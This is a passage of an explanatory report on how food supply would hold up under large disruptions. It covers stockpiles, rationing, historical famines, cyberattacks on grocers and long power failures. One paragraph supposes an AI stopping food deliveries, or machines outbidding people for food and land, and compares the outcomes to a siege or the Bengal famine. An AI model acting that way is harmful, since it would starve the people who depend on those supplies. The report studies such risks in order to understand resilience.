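The British government has no national food stockpile to add to this and, as of April 2026, had no plans to create one, according to the food minister Angela Eagle (2026) in *Food Supply*. Eagle argued that Britain's variety of suppliers and strong domestic production made it secure, but neither would help if nothing could reach the shops.

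Switzerland's supply agency decides which goods the country must stockpile, including sugar, rice, cooking oil and bread grain. The food stocks cover average national needs for two to four months, depending on the product, according to National Economic Supply's *Range of compulsory stocks*. Finland's government owns about nine months' worth of grain, which it pays private companies to store.

Reserves of this size would give a city much more time. If deliveries fell to half and people kept eating normally, a ten-day stock would last 20 days and a two-month stock would last four months. In Zhang and Jiang's model, Shanghai would need no deliveries for about 60 days if it had two months' grain and oil instead of 15 days'.

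But the Swiss and Finnish figures are national averages, and someone would still have to mill the grain and take it to the cities. Sweden has begun building grain reserves and is considering buying mobile mills to grind the grain in an emergency.

### An illustration: ten million people on half deliveries

The timeline below illustrates what might happen in a hypothetical city of ten million people, with Shanghai's diet, farms and reserves, if deliveries of every food fell by half and stayed at that level. It is not a forecast for any real city. By Zhang and Jiang's standard, the city would have enough food for a 21-day disruption but not for a 30-day one.

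According to Zhang and Jiang's data, each resident normally gets about 2,900 kcal a day. Local farms and half of normal deliveries would provide about 1,700. The reserves hold another 27,000 kcal per person, nearly all of it in grain and oil. If people kept eating normally, they would each use 1,200 kcal of the reserves a day, and the reserves would last about 22 days. If the city limited everyone to 2,100 kcal a day after the first week, they would each use only 400, and the reserves would last until about day 53.

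The table compares a city that starts rationing after a week with one that never does. In the city without rationing, half the residents have enough money or stored food to keep eating normally, and the other half get whatever remains.

| Time | With equal rations from day 8 | Without rationing |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | Shops run short of fresh meat, milk and fruit. People buy extra rice, flour and oil, and many shelves are soon empty. | The same |
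| Day 8 | Everyone gets 2,100 kcal a day. | Prices rise, and poorer people begin to miss meals. |
| About day 22 | Nearly half of the reserves remain. | The reserves run out. The poorer half of the city is left with about 500 kcal a day. |
| About day 53 | The reserves run out, and the ration falls to 1,700 kcal. | The poorer half has been starving for a month. Babies, old people and the sick are dying. |
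| Days 70–120 | People are hungry and losing weight, but hunger alone kills few healthy adults. | Large numbers of previously healthy adults die. |

For the last row, we assume that a lean adult has 10 kg of fat to burn. Eating 500 kcal a day, an active person would use that up in about 47 days and a resting person in about 100. Many of the deaths could come sooner because of cold or an epidemic.

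A population can live on about 1,700 kcal a day for some time if it shares the food well. The men in the Minnesota experiment survived 24 weeks on slightly less. According to VoxEU, average consumption in Japan fell from 2,000 kcal before the attack on Pearl Harbor to 1,680 by the end of the war, but famine caused no excess deaths there during the war. Tuberculosis and vitamin deficiencies became more common, and children grew less. The margin was thin, and VoxEU reports that famine killed 100,000 people in Tokyo in the second half of 1945.

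In the city without rationing, five million people would be living on little more food than Leningrad's dependants had at the worst of the siege. If they died at Leningrad's rate in February 1942, about 8,000 would die each day, and a million would die in about four months. A city that still received half its normal deliveries could therefore suffer mass death, but only if it shared its food very badly and the disruption lasted more than half a year.

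Governments might find it difficult to start rationing within a week. Britain's government could ration food through emergency regulations under a 2004 law, but the National Audit Office describes these powers as untested. The food ministry also has no power to order businesses to act in an emergency. In past shortages, supermarkets have limited how many of certain items each customer could buy, which slows panic buying but doesn't guarantee that anyone gets food.

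### Famines in which villagers died first

Famine can be deadlier in the countryside than in cities, although the timeline treats the city as the place in danger. In Ukraine's famine of 1932–34, about 3.6 million of the 3.9 million excess deaths were in the countryside, according to *Regional variations of 1932–34 famine losses in Ukraine* by Wolowyna, Plokhy and colleagues. That was about 164 deaths per 1,000 rural people, compared with 40 per 1,000 in the towns. An earlier estimate in *Demography of a man-made human catastrophe* by Rudnytskyi, Levchuk and colleagues is almost identical, but several of the same researchers produced both, so they aren't independent evidence.

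The total number of deaths is disputed. *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?* (Ó Gráda, Li and Lumey, 2023) compares the estimate of 3.9 million with another of 2.6 million, which differs mainly because it uses a different figure for how many people left Ukraine. Even if the lower total is right, villagers still suffered more than townspeople unless the estimated split between town and country is very inaccurate.

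The Soviet government had forced peasants onto collective farms, taken control of their harvests and made itself responsible for feeding the towns. When the towns ran short of food in 1931, it gave ration cards to state employees and their families. Peasants and people without political rights, who together made up more than 80% of the Soviet population, got none. Rations were larger for people whose workplaces were more important to industry. The two highest-priority groups made up 40% of cardholders and received nearly 80% of the food.

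The industrial Donetsk region had the lowest death rates, at 26 per 1,000 in towns and 88 in the countryside. The Kyiv region had the highest rate in towns, at 69, and one of the highest in the countryside, at 227. Wolowyna and colleagues had expected the most deaths in the south, the main grain-growing area, but the Kyiv and Kharkiv regions further north lost more. They tested several explanations, and none fitted every region. Living near large wheat fields didn't protect people whose wheat the state could take.

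About 293,000 people also died in the towns, and in 1934 the excess death rate was slightly higher there than in the villages. By then the worst of the rural famine was over. About nine-tenths of all the excess deaths came between March and August 1933. In the Kyiv region, grain consumption per adult roughly doubled once the new harvest came in, from 230 grams a day to 472.

In Bengal in 1943, money and jobs largely determined who could get food, as ration cards had in Ukraine. About 2.1 million people died, or 3% of the population, according to VoxEU. Sen's *Poverty and Famines* describes the famine as largely rural. The government and large employers supplied many people in Calcutta with subsidised food, while rural labourers faced prices far above their wages. How much food there was is disputed. VoxEU agrees with Sen's critics that there was a real shortage, because officials who searched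 for hoarded food in the autumn of 1943 found almost none. A shortage would help explain why prices rose so much, but not why hunger was so much worse in the villages than in the city.

China's famine of 1959–61 was the largest of all. Ó Gráda and colleagues say the most commonly cited death toll is about 30 million, though historians still dispute it. Officials took grain from rural communes to feed the cities and meet state quotas, even where this left too little for the farmers.

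In Zhaoyuan, a rural county in Shandong province, the death rate rose from 13.5 per 1,000 people in 1958 to 21.7 in 1961. In *Nutrition deficiency increases the risk of stomach cancer mortality*, Li, Li and colleagues (2012) estimate that farmers' food supplies provided close to 800 kcal a day in 1960 and 1961, which they treat as roughly the least a person needs to stay alive. The estimate is rough because it is based on grain supplies, with an allowance for other foods. Deaths in the county stayed above normal until 1963, two years longer than in the province as a whole.

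Sieges and blockades raise death rates more in towns than in the countryside, because food can no longer reach the towns. The siege of Leningrad is the extreme case. The difference was smaller in the western Netherlands in 1944–45, where excess deaths came to just under 1% of townspeople. The rural west had 12,500 excess deaths, or about 0.7% of its people, according to research cited by de Zwarte and colleagues. Fighting may have caused many of the rural deaths, so the gap in deaths from hunger was probably wider than these percentages suggest.

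If an AI stopped deliveries, the result would be more like a siege. People in cities would be in the greatest danger, while food piled up on farms. If machines or their owners slowly outbid people for food and land, the result would be more like the Bengal famine. Transport would still work, but it would carry food away from anyone who couldn't pay for it, including rural labourers who lived beside the fields.

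A government trying to feed a city could also cause famine in the countryside. If lorries were scarce and the capital was starving, officials might seize grain from the nearest farming districts and use every available vehicle to move it. This could save more people than it harmed if the farms had plenty to spare. But in Ukraine and China, officials took food that villagers needed to survive.

### Who in the countryside would have food

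People in the countryside would do better than people in cities during a siege-like disruption only if they could get food produced nearby. Most rural people in rich countries don't farm. They drive to a supermarket or use a village shop, and these are often supplied by the same companies that supply cities. If fuel ran short, a family 20 miles from the nearest large shop could find it harder to collect a ration than a city family. Rural people do have some advantages, such as larger gardens and neighbours who farm.

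Many farmers buy nearly all their food too, because a modern farm usually specialises in a few products. An average hectare of American wheat yields about 3.4 tonnes, enough to give 14 people 2,100 kcal a day for a year, so 100 hectares could in principle feed 1,400 people. But farmers sell much of the crop in the months after the harvest, so the barn may be almost empty by early summer. People can boil whole wheat or grind it by hand, but this is slow, and they would still need other foods to stay healthy. A farm that grows rapeseed, sugar beet or grass has even less that a family could eat straight from the field.

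Livestock farms depend on deliveries as well. British farms spent £7.8 billion on animal feed in 2023, along with £1.9 billion on energy and £1.4 billion on fertiliser, according to the UK government. Pig and poultry farmers rely especially on soybean meal, and British farmers grow only about 2,000 hectares of soybeans. Cattle and sheep can live partly on grass, but many pig and poultry farmers would have to slaughter their animals early if feed deliveries stopped. Their neighbours might then have plenty of meat for a short time, especially if they could freeze or salt it, but few animals would be left to replace it.

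A lack of fertiliser would take longer to cause hunger. Britain uses about two million tonnes of nitrogen a year on its land, about half from manure and half from imported fertiliser or raw materials. A farmer whose fertiliser didn't arrive in spring would still have whatever was in the barn, and wouldn't know how much the crop had suffered until harvest. A disruption of a few weeks at the wrong time could therefore reduce next year's food while barely affecting this year's.

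Many smallholders in poorer countries are less vulnerable than city dwellers because they eat much of what they grow and store it at home. If supermarket computers failed in the capital, a family with several months' maize at home might hardly notice. A global catastrophe would therefore mainly kill people who buy their food, unless something also ruined harvests or took food from those who grow it.

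But not all smallholders are self-sufficient. Some grow coffee or cotton and buy their staple food. Others run out of grain in the months before the harvest and have to buy more when prices are highest. Landless labourers living among them may have no stored food. These villages would be safest from a disruption just after the harvest. A few months later, many families could be nearly as dependent on the market as people in a city.

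### Leaving the city

When food can't reach people, they often try to go to the food, which requires less transport. A person living on wheat alone needs about 230 kg a year to get 2,100 kcal a day. In a city, that wheat has to be delivered repeatedly, whereas a person who moves to a farming area makes only one journey.

Leaving could also help those who stay. In the imaginary city on half deliveries, the ten million residents would eventually have 1,700 kcal each per day. If two million left and deliveries stayed the same, the remaining eight million would have about 2,100 kcal each, which would meet Zhang and Jiang's energy requirement, though not necessarily their rules on fat and protein.

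The effect on the countryside would depend on how widely the newcomers spread out. Suppose two million of them moved to an area where five million people normally had 2,900 kcal each a day. If the area kept its usual food supply and shared it equally, everyone would have about 2,100 kcal. If the newcomers all settled among only one million of the residents and shared just those residents' usual supply, everyone would have less than 1,000. A grain-growing district might have far more food than this in its silos, but villages would still struggle to provide enough clean water, toilets, doctors and heated rooms. Crowded, hungry newcomers would also spread infections to their hosts.

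Famines have often driven huge numbers of people to move. In the Chinese province of Henan in 1942–43, about two million people died and another two to three million fled, according to VoxEU. Many people in occupied Greece also left to find food, despite wartime restrictions. In Bengal, starving villagers walked to Calcutta, where food was easier to find.

Governments don't always let people leave areas that are short of food. In early 1933 the Soviet government forced migrants back to their villages and tried to stop others from setting out. Some got out anyway, but the measures trapped many people where food was hardest to find. A present-day government might close the roads out of a city to ordinary traffic for less brutal reasons, such as keeping them clear for food lorries or slowing an epidemic, but it would then have to feed the people it kept there.

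People with cars, fuel, savings or relatives in the countryside would probably leave first, so more of those who stayed would be old, ill or poor. The city might also lose the drivers, electricians and water engineers needed for its recovery. If enough of them left, deliveries might fall below half, and the extra food per person would disappear. Officials could reduce this danger by giving essential workers and their families reliable rations, as many governments did in wartime.

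The Dutch evacuation of children to the north-east in early 1945 was successful, but it included only about 9% of the at-risk children aged 4 to 15. The organisers had a foster family ready for each child and gave priority to those who were already malnourished. Two million people leaving a city in a few days would have no such arrangements, and many might run out of fuel before they found anywhere with food to spare.

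## What happened when food companies lost their computers

Since 2021, several large food companies have run for days or weeks without important computer systems. Some of their shops ran badly short of fresh food, but people could still eat because staff moved goods using paper lists and customers went to other shops. These cases are evidence against the idea that losing software would quickly starve a country, but in most of them only one company's systems failed.

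### From JBS to Albert Heijn

JBS, the world's largest meat processor, discovered a cyberattack on 30 May 2021. It closed its American beef plants, which handled roughly a fifth of the country's beef, and some plants in Australia. All of them were running again by 3 June, and JBS said it had lost less than a day's production. Cold stores and shops held enough meat to cover the gap.

Two British grocers had longer outages in spring 2025. Marks and Spencer (M&S) discovered an attack on 19 April and switched off many of its systems to protect them. It took no online orders for nearly seven weeks, according to Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025). Some shelves emptied, but all the shops kept trading, as its chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). M&S expected to lose £300 million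 in profit before insurance payments. Much of that loss came from clothing and homeware, a third of which M&S normally sells online, so the figure is a poor guide to the effect on food.

Co-op detected an attack on 25 April and a week later shut down much of its back office, including systems for ordering food. Its executives told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that depots returned to manual methods and that the company restored service after about two weeks. Meanwhile, shelves grew emptier by the day, Sillars (2025) reported in *Co-op updates on recovery after cyber attack forced empty shelves*. ThaiCERT's *Cyberattack on Co-op Causes Over $275 Million in Losses* (2025) reported that Co-op lost about £206 million in revenue and that some shortages lasted several weeks.

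The executives' account may be a little too favourable. They said card payments kept working, but Retail Gazette's *Co-op reroutes stock to rural stores amid cyber attack disruptions* reported that some Co-op shops briefly took only cash. They also said that Nisa, a chain of independent shops that Co-op supplies, was unaffected, but Sillars lists Nisa among the shops that ran short.

United Natural Foods (UNFI), an American distributor that supplies Whole Foods and many other grocers, shut down its entire network on the evening of 6 June 2025. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the outage affected all of UNFI's business systems nationwide, from ordering to shipping. Managers couldn't call warehouse staff to tell them not to come in. Two days later, some forklift drivers returned and prepared shipments with pen and paper. At a Whole Foods in Manhattan, the shelves for ice cream, white bread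 and yoghurt were empty. UNFI (2025) reported that it was shipping from the vast majority of its warehouses by 13 June and had restored its core systems by 26 June.

UNFI's lost sales give a rough idea of how much food failed to arrive. The company lost $350–400 million of sales, according to Claims Journal (2025). It normally sells about $31.7 billion a year, or $87 million a day, so it lost between 4.0 and 4.6 days' sales. If the loss was spread over the 20 days from the shutdown to 26 June, UNFI still delivered nearly 80% of its normal supplies. If all of the loss came in the first week, it still delivered about a third of its normal supplies that week.

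In October 2026 an attack hit a much larger company, the Dutch supermarket group Ahold Delhaize. The company took systems offline across most of its American and European brands, according to Martin's *Ahold Delhaize confirms 'malicious actions' behind cyber outages affecting grocery brands* (2026). The shops stayed open, but several distribution centres stopped operating at its Albert Heijn chain, which sells more than a third of Dutch groceries. The chain expected fruit and vegetables to run short, and bread, frozen food and long-life goods to be less affected, according to Hart van Nederland's *Albert Heijn waarschuwt voor lege schappen komende dagen* (2026).

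The disruption from the cyberattack began on Sunday 11 October. Albert Heijn had fully resumed deliveries to its shops by Thursday (Nieuws.nl, *Albert Heijn hervat reguliere leveringen aan winkels*, 2026), but online orders were down for 11 days (trend.at, *Hacker-Angriff kostet Ahold Millionen*, 2026). Its owner, Ahold Delhaize, expects to lose €200–250 million of sales (Gore-Langton, *Cyberattack to cost Ahold Delhaize up to €250m in lost sales*, 2026). That is no more than a day's sales for the whole group, given its quarterly revenue of €23.1 billion (Analist.nl, *Marktcommentaar*). The Dutch shops probably lost a larger share of their own sales.

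On 12 October, refrigerators at about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets warmed overnight to 50 °C for about six hours, and shops had to throw away fresh and frozen food. Newsday's *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026) reported that the shops were restocking two days later and that the finance minister saw no risk to the country's food supplies. CBS News' *More grocery stores in Europe report fridge and freezer temperature spikes* said that grocers in at least three European countries reported more such failures in early November.

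### What kept people fed

Apart from the spoiled food in France, these attacks left most food, warehouses and lorries intact. The companies mainly lost information, such as which goods each shop needed and where those goods were in the warehouse. Staff can replace some of that information by counting stock, phoning shops and guessing.

Companies can also make manual work easier by sending fewer products. While UNFI's systems were down, its partner National Co+op Grocers asked it to keep supplying top-selling products. Albert Heijn restarted deliveries of long-life goods before fresh ones, according to Hart van Nederland's *Albert Heijn krijgt bevoorrading weer op gang, versproducten volgen later* (2026). People could live on a few dozen staple foods, though they would dislike a shop that sold nothing else. Manual work can therefore prevent starvation even when service is far below normal.

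Working by hand is slow and expensive, though. It cost UNFI about $20 million in extra labour, spoiled food and inefficiency, according to Distribution Strategy's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025). Dutch supermarkets normally receive several deliveries a day, and Pieter Zwaan of the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch research organisation, told Newsday that companies couldn't keep up that pace without computers and electricity. They could send fewer, larger deliveries, but that works better for rice and tinned beans than for lettuce, which spoils quickly.

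Some of the delay came from the companies' own caution. M&S told MPs that it had chosen to take systems down, and that more than half of its systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack. Co-op kept part of its network closed for about a week while it rebuilt roughly 40 key pieces of equipment. A company whose customers were starving could take more risks and restart sooner, though that might backfire if the attackers still had access.

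Rival shops made up much of the shortfall. Jumbo, Lidl and other Dutch chains had more customers while Albert Heijn's shelves were empty, and some brought in extra stock, according to Hart van Nederland's *Albert Heijn start systemen weer op, concurrenten merken extra drukte* (2026). A minister told the Dutch parliament that deliveries to other chains were normal.

How much rivals have to do depends on the size of the companies that fail. If companies with a share s of the market lose a fraction f of their deliveries, the others must increase their sales by

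s × f ÷ (1 − s).

If a company with 5% of the market lost half its deliveries, its rivals would have to sell 2.6% more to make up the shortfall, which they might hardly notice. If the company had 35% of the market, roughly Albert Heijn's share, they would have to sell 27% more. If companies with 80% of the market lost half their deliveries, the remaining shops would have to triple their sales, which would be impossible at short notice.

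Food stored at home also helps. The Dutch government advises households to keep enough for three days, and a report that Zwaan co-wrote recommends eight. Albert Heijn took four days to resume all its deliveries. If every Dutch chain had failed in the same way, a household with three days' food might have gone hungry on the fourth day, but nobody healthy would have starved.

### Islands with one main supplier

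Rivals were much less help on the Scottish islands, where Co-op is often the only large shop. The Islay shop has no large warehouse, so it normally gets a delivery almost every day and puts the food straight onto the shelves. Fresh fruit, vegetables, meat and milk ran short within a couple of days, a councillor told STV News (*'My son had to send me shopping from England'*). A restaurant owner found the shop full one day and empty the next, and blamed panic buying. Reaching another supermarket would probably have meant an overnight trip to the mainland.

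The shortage was hardest on people who couldn't go out to look for food. Liz Renfrew, who is 80 and can't leave her house to shop, relied on supermarket deliveries. She told STV News that for four weeks she hadn't received what she ordered, which is about twice as long as Co-op took to restore its systems. Her son bought groceries in the south of England and posted them to her, and a neighbour brought a casserole, but one week she had no milk. There was still some food on the island, so part of her problem was that she couldn't get to it.

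A second shop helped only if it had a different supplier. BBC's *Co-op cyber attack leaves island shop shelves empty* reports that Rupert Marshall, who runs a guest house on South Uist, drove 30 miles to another supermarket for milk and found that Co-op supplied it too and that it was rationing milk. The Press and Journal reported that community-owned shops on Barra and in the south of Skye could still offer essentials such as fruit and vegetables because their managers bought from other distributors.

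Co-op eventually gave its most isolated shops priority. It promised three times as much of the available stock to 12 shops and twice as much to another 20, according to BBC's *'Get the people fed' say islanders hit by Co-op cyber attack*. Retail Gazette warned that this could leave less for shops in towns. Most people there could shop elsewhere, but not everyone could do so easily. In Kirriemuir, a small mainland town, an elderly shopper without a car told The Courier that she would have to take a bus to the next town and carry her shopping home.

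These islands are the closest we have to a test of what happens when people have few other shops to use. The BBC reported that no one on Islay was starving, but the island still received some deliveries, its small shops stayed open, and the post and ferries still linked it to a mainland with plenty of food. If every grocer in Britain had failed, Renfrew's son might have had no food to send.

### If many companies failed together

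Shared systems can make several food businesses fail at once. Ahold Delhaize's outage disrupted brands in the United States, the Netherlands and Belgium, although the worst shortages were at Albert Heijn. Island FM reported that a separate co-operative in the Channel Islands had nearly empty shelves for a week because it received stock through the British Co-op. The French failure hit both independent shops and large chains, apparently because their refrigeration controls were similar.

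Companies with different owners and food suppliers may use the same software, so a customer who switches supermarkets may still depend on the same software company. In November 2024, an attack on Blue Yonder, which sells supply-chain software, disrupted Morrisons and Sainsbury's in Britain and staff scheduling at Starbucks in the United States. Morrisons used a slower backup process to keep goods moving, and the attack did not cause a national food shortage.

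During the Co-op outage, a supermarket worker in the Western Isles told The Press and Journal that some people were withdrawing cash specially to shop at Co-op. They could do this because the banks' computers and cash machines were still running. If card payments and cash machines failed across a whole country, shops could write down what customers owed or give food away, but they would need some assurance of getting their money back. Norman said that banks keep several layers of backup because they can't risk failing, so a payment failure on this scale is probably less likely than an outage at one grocer.

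Working without computers also depends on people who know how to do it. Norman told MPs that M&S shop staff had to work in ways they hadn't used for 30 years. Unlike him, many managers are too young to remember clipboards. Co-op had paper procedures ready, but its group secretary, Dominic Kendal-Ward, said a key question is how often a company tests them.

M&S and Co-op drew different lessons from this. Nick Folland, M&S's chief lawyer, advised companies to make sure they could run on pen and paper. Rob Elsey, Co-op's head of technology, called reliance on paper and pen "unsustainable" and wanted a separate set of computers for essential work. Elsey's approach could move more food, but it would fail if the same fault reached both sets of computers. Folland's advice seems the safer minimum for preventing starvation, because even a crude paper system can get staple foods to a shop.

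Automation could make paper a much less useful backup. M&S's big automated warehouse was still out of action on 8 July, 11 weeks after the company discovered the attack. A clerk using paper can replace an ordering program for a while, but may be unable to get food out of a warehouse where machines fetch it from racks that people can't safely reach. A food company that replaces its warehouse staff with robots also loses the people it would need in an outage.

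A national failure might still be survivable if companies coped as well as UNFI did. If every food company in a country delivered nearly 80% of normal supplies for three weeks, a city with Shanghai's usual diet would have about 2,250 kcal per person a day, slightly more than Zhang and Jiang's emergency standard. Most healthy adults would survive if people shared the food well.

That estimate is optimistic, because UNFI had outside specialists to help with repairs, and its suppliers and customers still had working computers. If hundreds of companies failed together, they would compete for the same specialists, and many of their suppliers and customers couldn't send or receive orders. Attackers who wanted to keep food from moving might also strike again after each repair, and none of these outages shows how companies would cope with that. Gruetzemacher's warning about complete collapse concerned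 economies losing their digital systems more widely, so the recovery of single companies doesn't disprove it.

Nobody is known to have died of hunger in any of these outages, although a few extra deaths among frail or housebound people would be hard to detect. The longest shortages lasted weeks but were only partial, and most were in rich countries with plenty of food nearby. Electricity and public telephone networks also kept working, so staff could ring suppliers, charge forklifts and pump diesel into lorries.

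## What a long loss of electricity would do to food

A long power failure over a wide area would harm food companies much more than losing their computers, because it would also disrupt fuel, transport, water and communications, which all depend on the grid. Researchers call this combined failure infrastructure loss. The main model of its effect on food suggests that a rich country could keep people alive through weeks or months of it by sharing food fairly, but that a year of it could cause famine.

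### What stops when the power fails

One of the most thorough accounts of a long blackout is a 2011 book by Petermann and colleagues, who interviewed experts for the German government. Florian Jehn's *The consequences of large scale blackouts* summarises it. Landline phones would fail within hours, and mobile networks soon afterwards. Electric trains would stop within minutes and block the tracks for diesel trains. Drivers could use the fuel in their tanks, but filling stations couldn't pump more, so private driving would fall sharply after the first day.

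Frozen food would spoil within days. Many animals on factory farms would die even sooner, because those farms rely on electric ventilation, heating and cooling. Most shops would run out of food within a few days, and they couldn't tell their warehouses what they needed. Mills and large bakeries also run on electricity, and many households couldn't cook flour or rice even if they had it. Shoppers couldn't pay by card or use cash machines, even though banks' central computers have emergency power.

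Germany has large food reserves, so distributing food would be the hardest task. Petermann and colleagues expected some places to cope much better than others. They didn't build a model, and they thought nobody could predict much beyond the first week.

People can work around a lost computer program much more easily than a lost power supply, because nobody can grind a city's flour or chill its milk by hand. Generators help only while someone can bring them fuel.

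Relying on software can also make a blackout worse. In simulations by Herwix, Tieman and colleagues (*What Happens When the Machines Stop?*, 2023), food systems that used more digital technology were considerably less able to cope with extreme blackouts. This gives companies another reason to keep staff who can work on paper.

In 2008, an ice storm in southern China caused a power failure that disrupted water, railways, hospitals and supply chains, and 11 provinces had food shortages and rising prices, according to *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024). The failure did not cause a famine, and much of the country still had power. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a failure in one service doesn't always spread to the services connected to it, because spare equipment, other suppliers and emergency services can contain it.

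### Venezuela in March 2019

A blackout across Venezuela began on 7 March 2019 and lasted five days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Venezuela has its electricity back, for now*. The government blamed an American cyberattack. Engineers thought the more likely cause was a brush fire that eventually knocked out the hydroelectric plant supplying 80% of the country's power.

About 2,000 tonnes of meat spoiled in the first two days, according to the national ranchers' association. In the city of Maracaibo, people ransacked about 500 businesses. When the power came back, surges burned out refrigerators and computers. Water pumps still didn't have enough electricity, and one retired woman in Caracas had running water for half an hour a day.

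Theft and the fear of it reduced supplies further. A Caracas grocer ordered half his usual stock because he expected looting. Robbers stopped a lorry on its way to a fruit seller and took all 260 cartons.

Power cuts continued into April. Caracas Chronicles' *Amid the Blackouts, Remaining Businesses Barely Survive* (2019) describes El Vigía, where people had electricity for only a couple of hours a day, at a voltage too low to start a fridge. A small supermarket there had a generator, but it broke down twice in three weeks. The cuts also left farms short of pumped water. Farmers planted 17,500 hectares of rice that year, a third of the previous year's area.

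It is hard to say how much of this hunger and disorder the blackouts caused. Venezuela's economy had already shrunk by about half since 2014, its farms met only about 20% of the country's food needs, and farmers couldn't find seeds or fertiliser. Blackouts had been getting worse since 2010, according to Chatham House's *Reforming Venezuela’s electricity sector* (2021). Some economists predicted a famine in 2019, but nobody declared one.

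### The model of Blouin and colleagues

*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of how power failures affect food and checks it against the Venezuelan blackouts. The model links the electric grid, liquid fossil fuels, the internet, transport and the human workforce. It is a system-dynamics model, which moves forward through time and updates each system according to the state of the others. For example, a loss of electricity can reduce the supply of fuel, which reduces deliveries and makes it harder for people to get to work.

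Several shortages at once can cut deliveries by more than the worst of them would alone. Suppose a blackout leaves a distributor with 70% of its drivers and 60% of its fuel, and only half of its orders get through. If the scarcest of these sets the limit, the distributor can deliver half of its normal supplies. But if drivers, fuel and orders are often missing at different times and places, deliveries could fall to 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21% of normal.

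When Blouin and colleagues ran their model on Venezuela, its results matched the observed effects well. This is useful evidence that the model is accurate for the first week or so, but much weaker evidence that it is accurate for a failure lasting months in the United States, which has a far larger food industry and far more equipment to repair.

They then modelled two disasters in the United States. In the first, a cyberattack severely damages the grid, and repairs take weeks or months. Food consumption drops substantially, but there are probably still enough calories for everyone if people share food fairly.

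The second disaster is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which comes from a nuclear explosion far above the ground. The explosion doesn't directly harm anyone below, but its electromagnetic fields can damage electronics and grid equipment over a vast area. Blouin and colleagues assumed that the pulse affected most of the mainland United States, and found that a year-long recovery could lead to famine. According to Jehn, their more pessimistic version cuts grid availability by 60%, which leaves some of the grid running, and available calories still fall below 50% of their earlier level.

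Suppose each American got 1,200 kcal a day instead of 2,400. Someone who used 2,000 kcal a day would burn 10 kg of fat in about 112 days and 20 kg in about 225. Most healthy adults could probably survive a few months at this level, but many would not survive a year. If half the population kept eating normally, the other half would have no food, and most of them would die within about three months.

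The forecast for the cyberattack therefore depends heavily on fair sharing. The model's five systems don't include violence, hoarding or water supplies, and a national total can't show which towns or households go without. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* (Noy and Uher, 2022) cites research predicting that a long power failure would cause panic buying of petrol, bottled water and food that keeps. Hoarding leaves less food for people who reach the shops late or have little money, even though it doesn't destroy any. Robbery can reduce the total amount of food, as in Venezuela, if drivers refuse to travel and shopkeepers stop ordering.

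### Deaths from lost water and medicine

Many people would die from a lack of clean water or medical care before anyone starved. Most German waterworks would stop almost as soon as the power failed. People could use the water left in the pipes, and gravity would still supply some low-lying areas. Germany also has 5,200 emergency wells, separate from the mains, which could supply an average of about 15 litres per person a day. That is roughly a tenth of normal use, but enough for drinking, cooking and basic hygiene.

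Some countries don't have such wells. Without treated water and working sewers, diseases such as cholera could spread, and people might have no fuel to boil water. A food model that leaves out these diseases will underestimate deaths.

Petermann and colleagues expected most doctors' offices and pharmacies to close within days, and dialysis centres and nursing homes to need at least partial evacuation. They expected medical care to break down completely within about a week, after which most patients who needed life-critical treatment would probably die. Some hospitals with their own power could stay open but would have far too many patients.

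In a country of 340 million people, about three deaths per thousand people would be a million deaths. A national blackout could therefore cause mass death through lost medicine and dirty water, even if everyone had enough to eat.

*Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) concludes, more hopefully, that even if electricity failed worldwide, people could meet nearly everyone's need for things such as water, sanitation, shelter and medicine in the short and medium term. But a great many people could still die. If 99% of Americans got what they needed, 3.4 million would go without. People would also have to organise substitutes for the lost services within days, with few working phones.

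### Harvests without fuel or fertiliser

A power failure that lasted until the next harvest would also reduce how much food is grown. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated how a worldwide loss of infrastructure would affect wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which supply 57% of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into squares about nine kilometres across at the equator. For each square, they compared crop yields with climate, soil, and the use of nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery.

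Their model has the form

expected yield = e^(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …),

where each x is an input or a feature of the climate or soil, and each b measures its effect. Losing an input multiplies the yield by some fraction, whatever happens to the other inputs. For example, Moersdorf and colleagues estimated that losing irrigation could cut maize yields by up to 40%. If losing fertiliser cut them by another 30%, a field that lost both would produce 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of its usual crop.

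The researchers assumed that farmers could still use stored supplies in the first year. Electric irrigation pumps would stop, and farmers would have only about an eighth of the usual nitrogen fertiliser. But the world's stored diesel would last farms about 16 months, so tractors could keep working. From the second year, farmers would have to work without tractors, pesticides or factory-made fertiliser. Cattle would pull the ploughs, and their manure would provide about 8 kg of nitrogen per hectare, compared with the average of about 74 kg that fertiliser provides now.

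| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall once stocks are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do well in the first year because they take nitrogen from the air. The losses are largest where farming is most industrial. In North America and Oceania, yields fall by about 30% in the first year and 48% later. In Europe and South America, they fall by about 25% and then 44%. Some major growing areas, including parts of Central Europe, could lose up to 75%. Most African countries lose less, with an average for the continent of about 26% over the two periods. African farmers use fewer industrial inputs, so losing those inputs reduces their yields less, but many also start with lower yields.

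Several of these assumptions look optimistic. Moersdorf and colleagues assumed that the diesel would go to farms and petrol to essential transport, but most heavy lorries also burn diesel. They had no suitable data on improved seed varieties, and acknowledge that leaving these out probably makes their estimate of the losses too low. Their method also treats a mechanised farm that loses its tractors much like one that never had any, although the second farm already has the tools, animals and skills to work without them. Some of the relationships in the model may not be causal. For instance, it predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides.

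The world might still grow roughly enough calories to keep everyone alive. Farmers now harvest about 3 billion tonnes of these four crops a year. At the later yields, they would harvest about 1.65 billion tonnes, or 200 kg per person. That is slightly less than the 230 kg of wheat one person needs a year, but other crops could cover the difference. People would have to eat the grain that now feeds animals, and move grain out of places with a surplus. *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* gives a much higher estimate of how much emergency farming could add.

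### Trade after a worldwide failure

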